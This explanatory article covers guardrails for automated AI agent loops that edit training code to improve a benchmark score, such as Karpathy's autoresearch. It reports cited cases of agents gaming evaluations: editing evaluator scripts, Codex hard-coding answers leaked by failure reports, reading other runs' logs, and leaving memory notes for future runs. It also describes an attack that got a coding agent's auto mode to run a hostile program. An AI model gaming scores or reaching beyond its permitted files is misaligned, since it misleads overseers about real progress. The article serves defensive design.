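# Guardrails for AI agents that repeatedly edit code to improve a benchmark score

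## How the edit-and-test loop works and what can go wrong

An edit-and-test loop is a method for improving a computer program automatically. It uses an AI agent, which is a language model that can read files, change them and run commands. The agent edits the program, runs it and reads a score. It keeps the edit if the score has improved, and otherwise restores the old version and tries something else. The loop can repeat hundreds of times with no person watching, so it needs guardrails, which are limits on what the agent may change, how the edited program may run and which results count as progress.

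Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, made the method popular in March 2026 with a small public repository, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). It gives an agent a small language model to train overnight, and the user has a log of experiments to read in the morning. Others soon applied the same loop to ordinary software. Willison describes a variant that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran on Liquid, the company's template language, where around 120 automated experiments produced 93 commits (saved versions of the code). GitHub Next offers a general version, Autoloop, in which the user supplies a goal in plain English, the files the agent may modify and a command that outputs a number.

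### Three files and one score

Autoresearch trains a language model on a single graphics processor (GPU) and has three main files. `prepare.py`, which stays fixed, downloads the text, builds the tokenizer (which cuts text into the chunks, or tokens, that a language model reads) and contains the function that scores a trained model. `train.py` contains the model and the whole training procedure in about 630 lines, and the agent may change anything in it. `program.md` is a page of instructions in ordinary English that the human writes and the agent reads before starting.

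The agent can edit only `train.py`, the target file. The evaluator is the code and data that turn a run of the target file into a score. Most of the evaluator is in `prepare.py` and its data, but the line that calls the scoring function and prints the result is in `train.py`.

One edit, its run, its score and the decision to keep or revert it make up a trial. The best version so far is the incumbent, and the edited version that challenges it is the candidate. In outline:

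```
run train.py unchanged and record its score
incumbent = train.py

repeat until a person interrupts:
    candidate = incumbent + one edit by the agent
    commit the candidate to git
    train the candidate for 5 minutes, then score it
    if it crashed:
        fix a simple bug and rerun, or give up and restore the incumbent
    else if its score is lower than the incumbent's:
        incumbent = candidate
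    else:
        restore the incumbent
    write the result to a log
```

Each run trains for five minutes, not counting start-up, so the agent can complete about 12 trials an hour, or about 100 in a night. Karpathy fixed the training time rather than the number of steps so that large, slow models and small, fast ones are judged by how much they learn in five minutes on the same machine. As a result, people with different machines can't compare their results.

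The score is validation bits per byte, or `val_bpb`, and lower is better. It measures how badly the trained model predicts a fixed body of text, the validation set, on which every trial gets its score. At each position the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and its loss there is −ln *p*, in units called nats. The evaluator adds up these losses, converts the sum from nats to bits by dividing by ln 2, and divides again by the length of the text in bytes:

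val_bpb = (summed loss in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

A model that scores 1.0 needs an average of one bit to encode each byte of text, compared with eight in plain storage. *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), a third-party walk-through of the code, lists 40 × 524,288 tokens of validation text, about 21 million, all from one pinned file.

Dividing by bytes matters because the more usual measure, average loss per token, depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. A larger vocabulary has longer tokens, which are harder to predict. Suppose one tokenizer splits 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens, and a model using it has an average loss of 2.8 nats per token. A second tokenizer with a larger vocabulary splits the same text into 200 tokens, and a model using that one has an average loss of 3.5 nats per token. The second model's loss per token is 25% higher, but both models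 have a total loss of 700 nats on the same 1,000 bytes, which is 1.01 bits per byte.

This property matters little within a single session of autoresearch, because the tokenizer is part of `prepare.py` and its vocabulary stays at 8,192. It becomes useful when a person changes the set-up, for instance by following Karpathy's advice to try smaller vocabularies on a laptop. It doesn't make scores on different texts comparable, because simple children's stories are easier to predict than web pages, whatever the tokenizer.

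### What the loop achieved

VentureBeat reported that Karpathy's agent ran 126 trials overnight and lowered `val_bpb` by 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. He then left an agent running for two days on a 12-layer model. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 whose benefits added up and carried over to larger models. Together, these changes cut the "time to GPT-2" metric by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

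That figure comes from *nanochat*, the larger project that Karpathy stripped down to make autoresearch. It measures how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a test called CORE. The project's public table lists the 2.02-hour starting point under 4 March 2026, with Karpathy as one of two contributors. He announced the 1.80-hour figure when the two-day run ended.

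The speed-up is better evidence than the overnight fall in `val_bpb`. During the night the agent chose every change by one number on one body of text, so some of the fall could be luck or a close fit to that text. The speed-up involved a larger model and a different metric, CORE, which combines 22 separate evaluations according to nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes. Changes that merely suited the validation set would hardly have helped there. Still, the speed-up is one person's report of one project. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, lists it among the anecdotes in its survey of the evidence on how much agents accelerate AI research.

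The loop discards most of the edits it tries. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces the chart that Karpathy published at the launch, which shows 15 kept changes out of 83 trials, and mentions a bigger run on eight GPUs that kept 29 out of 276. Because discarding edits is so frequent, the mechanism that undoes them has to work every time.

Little of the loop is new. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, has for years run repeated experiments to choose a model's design and settings. Evolutionary program search changes programs at random, scores the variants and breeds from the better ones. Autoresearch also scores variants automatically and keeps the better one, but it is cruder than most evolutionary systems because it keeps only one program at a time instead of a population. Its new element is that the edits come from a language model, which can read the code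 and the results so far and guess what to try. *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the complaint that Karpathy had only rediscovered part of AutoML. Karpathy replied that neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that designs models, was "totally useless by comparison" because in autoresearch a language model writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and has access to the internet.

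He was more measured in a Hacker News thread started by simonpure. He said the agent differs from ordinary tuning of settings in three ways: it can change any code, it can home in on a good value step by step instead of sweeping a whole range, and it needs no human involvement. He conceded that, without further prompting, many of the agent's changes did amount to tuning existing settings. A reader had asked how a standard method such as Bayesian optimisation would do with the same number of five-minute runs, which the headline results don't show.

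The critics seem right about most of what the agent did, and Karpathy seems right about what it could do. His point is the one that matters for guardrails, because an agent that writes arbitrary code can delete a timer or alter the scoring, while a conventional tuner can only pick values from a range that a person wrote down.

### Editing another program and editing the editor

The agent is Claude, Codex or a similar commercial tool, and it edits the training code of a different and much smaller model, as Kahn correctly says. The overnight run does not change the agent itself. VentureBeat wrongly described the agent as reading "its own source code". Karpathy's README opens with a mock history in which the code has become "a self-modifying binary that has grown beyond human comprehension", but his repository contains no such program.

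An agent can also edit the code that runs it, such as its prompts, the tools it uses to open files, and the logic that determines how much of an error message it sees. These edits carry different risks. After a bad edit to `train.py`, the trial fails, and the undamaged agent reads the failure and restores the incumbent, losing five minutes. But an edit that makes the agent's file-reading tool drop the last lines of long files may not cause a crash. If the test uses only short files, the candidate may pass, even with a better score for some unrelated reason, and become the incumbent. The agent then makes every later edit without seeing the ends of long files, including any edit meant to repair the tool.

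Autoresearch lets the agent decide whether to keep or revert each edit, which is tolerable while the agent stays intact. If the loop also edits the agent's own code, an edit can break the agent that makes this decision. The code that scores each candidate and restores the best version so far therefore has to run where the edits can't reach it, and somebody has to keep a copy of an agent that is known to work.

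A small change would turn autoresearch into this kind of loop. `program.md` contains the agent's instructions. Karpathy expects people to improve the file over time, and Tan quotes him as saying that AI wrote 90% of his own copy. As long as a human chooses which version to use, the agent isn't modifying itself. If the agent also rewrote `program.md`, and the loop kept whichever version led to the best scores, each edit to the file would change the instructions the agent follows when it makes the next edit.

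### Accidents, chance and reward hacking

Accidents are probably the most common source of trouble. A candidate may contain a typo, need more memory than the machine has, or never finish. One user who left the loop running overnight on a Mac Mini found that 26 of 35 experiments had failed or crashed, according to VentureBeat. A crash does little harm if the loop detects it and moves on. A runaway job that occupies the GPU until morning wastes the whole night, and a candidate that deletes files or fills the disk can do damage well outside the experiment.

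A less obvious problem is that the loop sometimes keeps a change that improves nothing (a false keep). Two runs of identical code can differ in score because of random numbers or hardware timing (seed noise), and the loop keeps every change that comes with a lower score. For example, the last kept change in the launch chart was a switch of the random seed from 42 to 137, as a reader pointed out in simonpure's thread, although Tan wrote in the caption that every kept change helped. The seed only sets which random numbers the training run draws, so changing it can lower the score by luck but does not improve the training method. Reusing one validation set is a related worry, and one user asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" it.

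Reward hacking means improving the score without doing better at what the score's designer wanted to measure. The *Reference Guide* gives this as the reason for keeping `prepare.py` fixed, because an agent that controlled the scoring, the choice of data or the timing could "improve" its result by changing the benchmark instead of the model. This can happen without malice, since the agent is told to lower a number and some edits lower it without improving the training.

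The seed change shows that chance and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart. Calling it cheating seems harsh, because the rules allowed any edit to `train.py` and the agent logged the change accurately. But if an agent tried fifty seeds and kept the best, most people would call that reward hacking.

A builder has to distinguish lucky scores, gamed scores and honest mistakes, because a fix for one often does nothing for another. Repeating a run will expose a lucky score, but a gamed score can be just as good the second time. Locking the evaluator's files prevents tampering but doesn't reduce seed noise. An agent that isn't gaming the benchmark can still make typos. In the log, real, lucky and gamed improvements can all appear as a lower `val_bpb` marked "keep".

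### Advisory and enforced constraints

An advisory constraint is a rule that the agent is only told to follow, usually in its prompt. An enforced constraint is a rule that software applies whatever the agent does, and that the agent can't alter. For example, "Do not modify `prepare.py`" is advisory if it is only a line in `program.md`. It becomes enforced when the operating system blocks writes to the file and the agent's account can't remove that restriction.

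After an autonomous research project of his own, Meiklejohn likewise concludes in *The Safeguards Have to Run* that a natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard but cannot enforce it. In his view, data reserved for later should have been inaccessible until a recorded release step, and a run whose code contradicted its written method should have stopped before producing results that depended on it. Without such checks inside the process, he argues, a person has to reconstruct afterwards what the program did, so the automation mostly creates auditing work.

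The limits that autoresearch places on its agent are mostly advisory. Code in `train.py` stops training after 300 seconds, but the agent may change anything in that file, including the time limit. The instructions tell the agent not to change the scoring function, but nothing else prevents it. Karpathy also advises users to start the agent with all permissions disabled, by which he means the permission checks that would otherwise interrupt an unattended run. GPU memory is about the only limit that no edit can remove, because a model too large for it will crash.

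Advisory rules also depend on their wording. In a fork of *autoresearch* for Apple computers, one line of the instructions forbids the agent to modify `prepare.py`, while another tells it to "minimize modifications" to the same file. The agent must never pause for questions once the loop has begun, so it has to choose which line to follow.

The original worked despite all this. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a short reading of the code, observes that nothing technical prevents the agent from removing the time limit or tampering with the evaluation, and concludes that the prompt is a sufficient harness, "at least for this setup and using claude". The results give that conclusion some support, since the gains carried over to a larger model and a different test, and gains from a rigged score would not have. But the project's author knew the code intimately and checked the winning changes on a second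 model. Someone who runs the same loop with another agent, on a score that is easier to game, and reads only the final number has much less reason to trust the prompt.

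## Limiting what the agent can edit

Autoresearch lets its agent edit only one file, `train.py`. Karpathy writes in the README that this "keeps the scope manageable and diffs reviewable". A diff lists the lines an edit added and removed. After a night of 100 trials, a person may have 15 or 20 kept diffs to read. They all change the same short file, so the reader can follow how each change builds on the one before. If the agent could edit any file, the reader would first have to work out which files mattered.

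The limit also keeps the evaluator the same from one trial to the next. The loop compares the candidate's score with the incumbent's, which makes sense only if the same code computed both scores on the same data. Suppose at trial 40 the agent changes how the evaluator loads the validation text, perhaps to get rid of a warning, and `val_bpb` falls from 0.98 to 0.95. The loop keeps the change. Scores from trial 40 onward then can't be compared with earlier ones, and nothing in the log marks where the evaluator changed.

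### A rule in the prompt

The weakest way to limit what an agent can edit is to tell it what the limits are. Autoresearch does only this, with instructions in `program.md`. Failure-First, a group that studies how AI systems fail, points out that nothing checks this file for changes. Anything that can edit the file can change the limits, so the file needs the same protection as the evaluator.

Telling the agent which files it may edit has some effect. Eun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, gave a Codex-based agent 40 maintenance tasks in a company's repository of more than 2,900 Java and XML files. The agent did each task once from the request alone and once with a "Boundary Contract", a machine-readable list of the files it may edit, may only inspect, must edit or must leave alone. A separate agent wrote the contracts from prepared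 notes on the repository, without seeing the expected answers. With the contracts, edits to files outside the expected set fell from 56 to 22, and the number of patches that met every requirement rose from 9 to 18.

A list of editable files also shows the agent where to look, which accounts for some of this improvement. To test for that effect, Eun and colleagues examined the 21 tasks in which both versions of the agent had edited at least one file in common. Unneeded edits still fell from 29 to 9 in those tasks. This suggests the agent used the permissions as well as the guidance on where to look, although the two versions may have differed in other ways. The pilot was small, with one attempt per task in each condition, and reviewers judged the patches without running the repository's full test suite.

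The contracts were advisory, and the pilot did not include an enforced version for comparison. A contract could itself list the wrong files as editable, so the 22 remaining edits may not all have broken a contract. Eun and colleagues suggest that advice may be enough to improve patches, but that preventing unwanted changes may require enforcement by the software in which the agent works.

An unattended loop runs so many trials that even rare rule violations need to be prevented. If an agent breaks a rule in 1% of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 trials is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a violation changes the evaluator and the loop keeps the change, it also affects every later trial.

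### Checking edits against an allowed list

A stronger method is to have software reject any candidate that changes a file not on a list of permitted files. For autoresearch, the list would have one entry. The check is quick and needs no judgement, but it can reject harmless candidates, for instance when a code formatter has tidied a file that the agent never opened.

Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, built the list of editable files into the editing tool. Their benchmark compares six research agents, including autoresearch, on 18 machine-learning tasks. The agents never write to files directly. An agent describes an edit, and the benchmark's code editor gets the patch from a language model and applies it only to files named in the task's `target_files` setting. The evaluation scripts and data-loading code are not on the list. To fit autoresearch into this arrangement, Zou and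 colleagues also moved the keep-or-revert rule from `program.md` into ordinary program code, so their version of the agent no longer decides what to keep.

Zou and colleagues say that the list makes tampering with the evaluation code "architecturally impossible". This is true of the editor, but the patched code still has to run, and it could then change files by itself. The benchmark therefore has three more defences:

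- Before the run, a static analyser, which inspects code without running it, blocks patches that contain dangerous shell operations or that could execute arbitrary code.
- During the run, the repository's version history is read-only, so that the code can't rewrite old commits or invent a false baseline.
- After the run, an integrity check confirms that the protected files and the history are intact.

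If any of these fails, the benchmark records a violation and undoes the change. It is unclear how often this happened, because the main reliability figure in *FML-bench* combines violations with crashes and time-outs. The static analyser is probably the weakest of the three, since it has to recognise harmful code from its text, and the same operation can be written in many ways. The integrity check, by contrast, only has to detect that a file has changed.

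The editor is harder to copy with Claude Code or Codex. These agents normally have a shell, a command line from which they can start any program, so their edits don't all pass through one tool. The check then has to examine the project folder after the agent has finished, and it misses changes made outside that folder. For example, Karpathy's `prepare.py` saves the tokenizer in a cache folder outside the repository, so the repository's diff wouldn't show a change to it. An ordinary diff also leaves out files that git has been told to ignore.

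Giving the agent narrow tools avoids much of this trouble. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let an agent write new rules for its own behaviour, but its tools can't reach the evaluator, the code that accepts or rejects each rule, or the record of past decisions. They assume that the agent isn't trying to get round these limits, an assumption that matters more when the agent's tools let it do more.

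### File permissions and hash checks

File permissions make the operating system refuse writes to protected files. They apply to every program that runs under the agent's account, including the candidate, whereas a check on the agent's edits doesn't cover anything the candidate does later. They are also compatible with Karpathy's advice to turn off the agent tool's own permission checks, because a refused write only produces an error message and the agent can carry on without anyone being awake.

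Read-only permissions protect a file only if the agent runs under a different account from the file's owner, because an owner can usually make the file writable again. The folder also needs protection, because on Linux and macOS the permission to replace a file comes from the folder that contains it. A read-only mount solves both problems by making the whole folder unwritable to the agent. A container, covered in the next section, is the usual way to set one up.

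An agent can still read a file that it can't edit. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) compared read-only tests with hidden ones, using coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from changing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1 because it cheated mainly by editing tests. It didn't prevent special-casing, in which the agent writes code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected answer. Hiding the tests completely brought cheating close to zero, but agents then did worse on the original tasks, whose tests match the specification and are useful to see. Performance on those tasks recovered when the tests were read-only instead.

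A hash check detects changes that permissions failed to prevent. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, any change to the file produces a different hash. The builder records the hashes of the protected files before the session and compares them after each trial. The list can include files anywhere on the machine, such as the cached tokenizer. For example, the software that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Aligning Autoresearch*, used at Meta, hashes every source document it supplies to the research agent and stores a read-only snapshot before a session starts.

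The hash check covers only the files on its list, and only at the moment it runs. If a program changes the evaluator, gets its score and restores the original file before the check, the hashes will still match. The recorded hashes must also be stored where the agent can't write, because otherwise it could replace them with hashes of the files it changed.

A matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, so it can't reveal errors that were there from the start. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, hashed their dataset and evaluator before running an autoresearch-style loop, and one of the labels turned out to be wrong. Claude Code and Codex, working separately, both reported it as a probable mistake and declined to fit their programs to it. The researchers corrected the label after all the runs had finished. This timing seems right, because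 correcting it partway through would have made earlier and later scores incomparable, just as tampering would.

### Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluator

The strongest of these methods makes the agent's copy of the evaluator irrelevant. The candidate runs and saves its output. A separate program, which the agent can't alter, then scores that output with an evaluator stored out of the agent's reach. Li and colleagues do their grading in a separate container for this purpose. Combined with the other checks, a trial looks like this:

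```
before the session:
    store the evaluator, its data and all hashes out of the agent's reach

for each trial:
    if a changed file is not on the allowed list: reject the candidate
    run the candidate and save its output
    if the hash of a protected file has changed: stop and alert a person
    score the saved output with the stored evaluator
```

A changed hash is reason to stop the loop, even when the clean copy will still give the right score. The files were supposed to be unwritable, so a change means that some other protection has failed.

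Autoresearch would need to be rearranged to work like this, because `train.py` itself calls the evaluation function. That function has to run the trained model, which is code that the agent wrote. Restoring a fresh copy of `prepare.py` before each run guarantees that the file is intact when the run begins, but the candidate's code runs in the same process as the evaluation function and can change the function in memory.

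The remedy is to run the model and the scorer in separate processes. The scorer sends text to the model, receives probabilities and calculates the loss itself. The score can still be wrong if the model uses tokens it is supposed to predict. A language model normally receives a whole passage at once, and its prediction at each position is meant to ignore later tokens. The agent's code has to enforce this, and an ordinary bug can break it. The model then has access to the token it is supposed to predict, and its score becomes far better than it should be. The scorer can test for this by changing the end of a passage and checking that the predictions for the beginning stay the same, apart from rounding.

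### RewardHackingAgents

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured what clean-copy scoring prevents and what it still allows. They gave language-model agents three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk from a table, classifying small photographs from CIFAR-10, and deciding whether sentences from SST-2 are positive or negative. Each task came in a fresh folder with a training script, an evaluation script and separate training, validation and test data. The agent proposed patches to these files, and the benchmark applied them and ran training and evaluation.

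An agent could cheat either by tampering with the evaluator, so that the reported score no longer matched the model's real performance, or by writing training code that read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen detected tampering by hashing the evaluation script and comparing the reported score with a trusted one. To detect reads of the test data, they logged every file that the training code opened.

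They ran the tasks under four regimes. "Mutable" had no protection. "Evalhashlock" scored the result with a clean external copy of the evaluator, and also recorded whether the agent's copy had changed. "Train_deny" blocked access to the test data during training. "Full_locked" did both. A scripted attacker, which tried both kinds of cheating in every episode, ran 120 times for each combination of model and regime. Two unscripted agents, whose prompt asked only for a better score, together ran 240 times for each combination. The two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen, gave the same rates:

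| Regime | Scripted attack: tampering succeeded | Scripted attack: test data read | Unscripted agents: episodes compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutable | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evalhashlock | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Train_deny | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Full_locked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted results are clear but not surprising. The attack was the same each time, so the repetitions show that the protections work reliably against that attack but are little evidence about others. The two middle rows are the useful ones, because they show that a clean evaluator did not protect the test data, nor did blocking the test data protect the evaluator. A loop with only one of these protections can still be cheated every time.

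The unscripted agents tried to change the evaluator in half of their episodes. No attempts to read test data during training were logged, but the log records file reads inside the main process and can miss files opened by other programs that the process starts. Under evalhashlock and full_locked, the benchmark replaces the reported score with the trusted one, so an edit to the evaluator can't affect the score. The zeros in those regimes therefore don't mean that the agents behaved better. As a control, Atinafu and Cohen ran an agent that made no edits, and their detectors never flagged it for cheating.

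The 50% rate may come from one agent that always edited the evaluator and another that never did, since each of the two unscripted agents ran half of the episodes. This explanation is plausible because the rate was also the same for both language models, although Qwen is more than six times the size of TinyLlama. But the paper gives no breakdown by agent, and two agents that each tampered about half the time would produce the same figure. If one agent did all the tampering, the 50% mainly reflects how many episodes Atinafu and Cohen assigned to each agent. Giving the tampering agent twice as many episodes as the other would have raised the rate to 67%.

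Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of the unscripted agents' episodes by 25–31%. The same increase in autoresearch would reduce a night's 100 trials to between 76 and 80. The actual slowdown would probably be smaller. Full locking added only about 2% for the agent that made no edits, and Atinafu and Cohen attribute most of the larger increase to the extra evaluations and checks that active agents trigger. Hashing a few source files takes a fraction of a second. Most of the added time would come from any second scoring run, which is short if scoring is quick compared with five minutes of training.

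The models were TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5. Both are older and much smaller than the models that now run such loops. This hardly matters for the protections, because a program without write access to the evaluator can't change it, however capable the model that wrote the program. But the rate of tampering can't be assumed to hold for stronger models. A weak model may edit the evaluation script because it hasn't understood which file it is supposed to improve, and the benchmark would count that as an attempt. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, including tampering with functions that affect the evaluation, and found that rates of exploitation varied widely between models, starting at 0%.

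The finding that no agent tried to read test data is the one least likely to hold for current agents. Askarbekuly and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and one of their Codex runs looked through the git database it shared with other runs. It read the logs of earlier experiments and the unfinished solution of a Claude run. Its instructions had neither suggested nor forbidden this.

### What the permitted file does when it runs

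The main gap in every method that checks only edits is that the candidate program can do whatever its account can do when it runs, unless something restricts it. It might overwrite another file or read the validation answers, and the diff would still show changes only to `train.py`. File permissions therefore have to apply to the account that runs the candidate as well as to the agent's own, and hash checks have to come after the run.

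In autoresearch, it is currently hard to stop the training code from reading the validation text, because the same process trains and scores the model and needs that text for scoring. Denying access during training, as train_deny and full_locked do, is much easier when scoring runs in a separate process under a separate account.

Even a candidate that touches no other file can contain the answers. Askarbekuly and colleagues found this in a practical task, where a program receives an automatic transcript of someone reciting the Quran and has to identify the verses and divide the transcript between them. The score adds up three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that never answers scores 2.0. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour, and could edit only their own solution file and helper files. The evaluator was read-only.

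Codex reached an average score of 0.0071, against 0.0783 for Claude (lower is better). Much of the difference came from memorised answers. The three Codex solutions contained 19, 39 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. One Codex solution also had a lookup table that matched a single garbled transcript to its verse. Codex was only modestly ahead after 13 experiments, about where Claude stopped, and gained the rest of its lead later by adding special cases for its remaining errors.

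None of the protections described so far would have caught this. Codex edited a file that it was allowed to edit, the evaluator's hash was correct, and a clean copy would have given the same score. The weakness was that the evaluator's failure report printed the correct verse numbers for each recording the program got wrong. Codex hadn't broken a rule either, since the instructions didn't forbid memorising.

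In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues removed the expected answers from the failure reports, kept 107 of the 258 recordings out of the search, told both agents that they had done so, and gave each run a fresh copy of the repository with no history and no test data. The memorised verse numbers disappeared from all the solutions. Because all four changes were made at once, the result doesn't show which one was responsible. Hiding the expected answers and scoring on unseen recordings seem likely to matter most, since the agent has less to copy and copying doesn't improve its score on the final test.

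Memorisation on that scale wouldn't help much in autoresearch, where the validation set has about 21 million tokens and `train.py` has a few hundred lines. It would help much more on a benchmark with 50 test cases. A reviewer can look for long tables of constants and for conditions that fit only one test case, which is easier when all the edits are in one file. Askarbekuly and colleagues could count the memorised verses with a short script because every verse number in their data has six digits.

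The researchers also found that information could pass between runs without appearing in any repository file. Twice, Claude saved notes to its long-term memory addressed to "future runs on this repo". The notes had no effect because the memory was tied to the folder path, and the researchers never reused a path. But the agent had still written outside its solution file, and the notes could have influenced a later trial. To start each session afresh, a builder has to clear the agent tool's memory and settings as well as the project folder.

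### Improvements outside the file

A strict limit also rules out some good changes. For small computers, Karpathy recommends a smaller vocabulary and a shorter sequence length, which is the amount of text the model processes at once. These settings may matter more on a laptop than anything the agent can change, but they are in `prepare.py`, and the agent can edit only `train.py`. Karpathy also suggests evaluating on less data. That setting is in `prepare.py` too, but the agent shouldn't control it because it is part of how the score is defined. A limit on whole files can't let the agent change the training settings without also letting it change the evaluation.

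Some of these choices could move into the target file, but each one needs thought. Bits per byte is designed to allow comparison between tokenizers, so the vocabulary could move, but the evaluator would have to count the bytes in the original text itself. Otherwise, an agent that controlled the tokenizer might also affect the byte count by which the evaluator divides.

A one-file rule is more limiting in larger projects. Karpathy acknowledged that the task is more complex at a frontier lab, where the training code is orders of magnitude bigger (Fortune, 2026). A useful change there may involve several files, and an agent restricted to one of them would either miss the change or squeeze it awkwardly into the permitted file. Eun and colleagues saw the same problem in ordinary software, where some of their agent's failures occurred because the contract was too narrow or left out a file that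 the task required. An allowed list can name several files, as it does in *FML-bench*, but it should exclude the evaluator. Each added file also gives the reviewer more to read.

If an agent finds that it needs a forbidden file, Eun and colleagues see three possibilities: it must stay within the boundary, it may ask a person or another agent to extend it, or it may extend the boundary itself and record why. The third would defeat the purpose in an unattended loop, because the agent would decide whether it may edit the code that computes the score it is trying to lower. Waiting for a person's reply doesn't suit an overnight loop either, but the agent could log the request and go on to another idea. In the morning, a person could decide whether to extend the boundary or make the change by hand. If the change affects the evaluator, the incumbent needs a new score before the loop restarts, because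 its old one came from different code.

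## Containing the edited program while it runs

`train.py` runs with all the permissions of the account that starts it. If that is the user's everyday account, a candidate can read private documents, delete other projects and use any password or key saved on the machine. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also warns that agent-written code can use any files, credentials and network connections available in its environment. A sandbox is an environment that contains only what a program needs and cuts it off from everything else.

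With the permission checks disabled, as Karpathy advises, the agent can use the same rights without asking. This removes only limited protection, because people often approve dangerous requests. Willison (2026) describes a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's "auto mode", in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions instead, would have blocked 89%. Auto mode can also be attacked. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run a hostile program in auto mode in 80% of attempts, by his own count. In a few runs the agent noticed the program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent from doing so.

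A sandbox limits what every action can reach, so it doesn't depend on a human or automated reviewer recognising a harmful action before it happens.

### Separate sandboxes for the agent and its program

The agent needs a network connection and a key or login to reach the company that runs its language model. The candidate needs only a GPU, the training text and somewhere to write its output. If both run in the same sandbox, the candidate can use the agent's connection and may be able to read its key.

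A loop needs one sandbox for the agent and another for the program it edits, because the agent can also run other commands. According to *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), an unrestricted shell command can read secrets, rewrite git history and install packages with the user's privileges.

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that some agents use no isolation while others run in full containers. A container is a closed-off set of files and processes that shares the host machine's operating-system kernel. In OpenHands, one of the surveyed agents, the controller runs outside the container and sends commands to a small server inside it, so programs that the agent starts have no direct access to the host's files.

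Claude Code has a built-in sandbox, but it is off by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, it covers shell commands and any processes they start, which would include `train.py`, but not the agent's own tools for reading and editing files. Its default limits are also too loose for this loop, because commands can write anywhere in the project folder, which contains `prepare.py`, and can read most of the disk, including files that hold credentials.

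Turning off the permission prompts weakens this sandbox further. Without anyone's approval, a command that fails inside it can run again outside, and commands can connect to servers that aren't on the allowed list. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false and `strictAllowlist` to true prevents both. A third setting, `failIfUnavailable`, makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start. Without it, if a required software package is missing, every command runs unprotected, and nobody may notice during an overnight run.

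Anthropic says to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime when permission prompts are turned off. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code will not start with prompts off as root, the account with full control of the system.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for approval prompts and for the sandbox. An unattended loop can combine the approval policy `never` with the sandbox mode `workspace-write`, so that a forbidden action fails instead of waiting for approval. The `danger-full-access` mode is unsuitable because it removes all file and network boundaries.

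### A fresh sandbox for each trial

The agent's sandbox can last all night, but each candidate should get a new one. A controller, meaning a small program outside both sandboxes, creates and deletes them:

```
before the session, with the network on:
    install the packages and download the data

for each trial, the controller:
    copies the candidate into a fresh container with
        an ordinary user account and no credentials
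        no network connection
        read-only training data and no validation data
        limits on memory, disk space and processes
    trains the model there
    scores it from a second container
    deletes both containers
    gives the agent the score and a short extract of the log
```

The agent can ask for a trial but must not be able to start containers itself, because it could then start one without the limits. Anthropic warns that access to the control socket of Docker, the most common container software, effectively gives access to the whole host.

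Each step prevents a different problem and has its own cost:

| Step | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh container or virtual machine | Files and processes left by one trial affect the next | Start-up time and lost caches |
| Ordinary user account | The candidate changes system files | Occasional permission errors |
| Read-only data | A bug deletes or alters the training text | Temporary files need a separate folder |
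| No credentials | The candidate uses or leaks keys and logins | A person has to fetch private data beforehand |
| No network | The candidate uploads data or downloads a ready-trained model | New packages have to wait for a person |
| Memory, disk and process limits | One candidate freezes the machine or fills the disk | A low limit rejects good candidates |
| Separate scoring container | The candidate's code alters the calculation of the score | More set-up and a little more time |

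The fresh container matters in autoresearch because each model has only five minutes to train. If an earlier candidate has left a process running on the GPU, the next candidate completes fewer training steps and gets a worse score. Deleting the container ends every process inside it. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), Codex-style agents run each task in its own sandbox for the same reason, to keep one run from contaminating another.

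Starting a container usually takes a second or two. Over 100 trials that adds about three minutes, which is less than a single training run. But if each trial only times a small function for one second, a two-second start would make the trial three times as long. A loop like this might run a batch of trials in one container and accept some risk that one trial affects the next.

Losing caches can add more time. Autoresearch compiles parts of the model before training, and a fresh container has no compiled code from earlier runs. Karpathy's five-minute limit excludes compilation, so recompiling doesn't lower the scores, but if it adds 30 seconds per trial, 100 trials take 50 minutes longer. The controller can save most of that time by supplying a read-only cache from the first, unedited run.

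A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic describes it as the strongest form of separation. It takes longer to start than a container, and giving it a GPU is more work. A container is probably enough for a training script and public data on a rented machine that holds nothing else. A virtual machine makes more sense on a computer that also holds customer data or other people's work.

### Network access and resource limits

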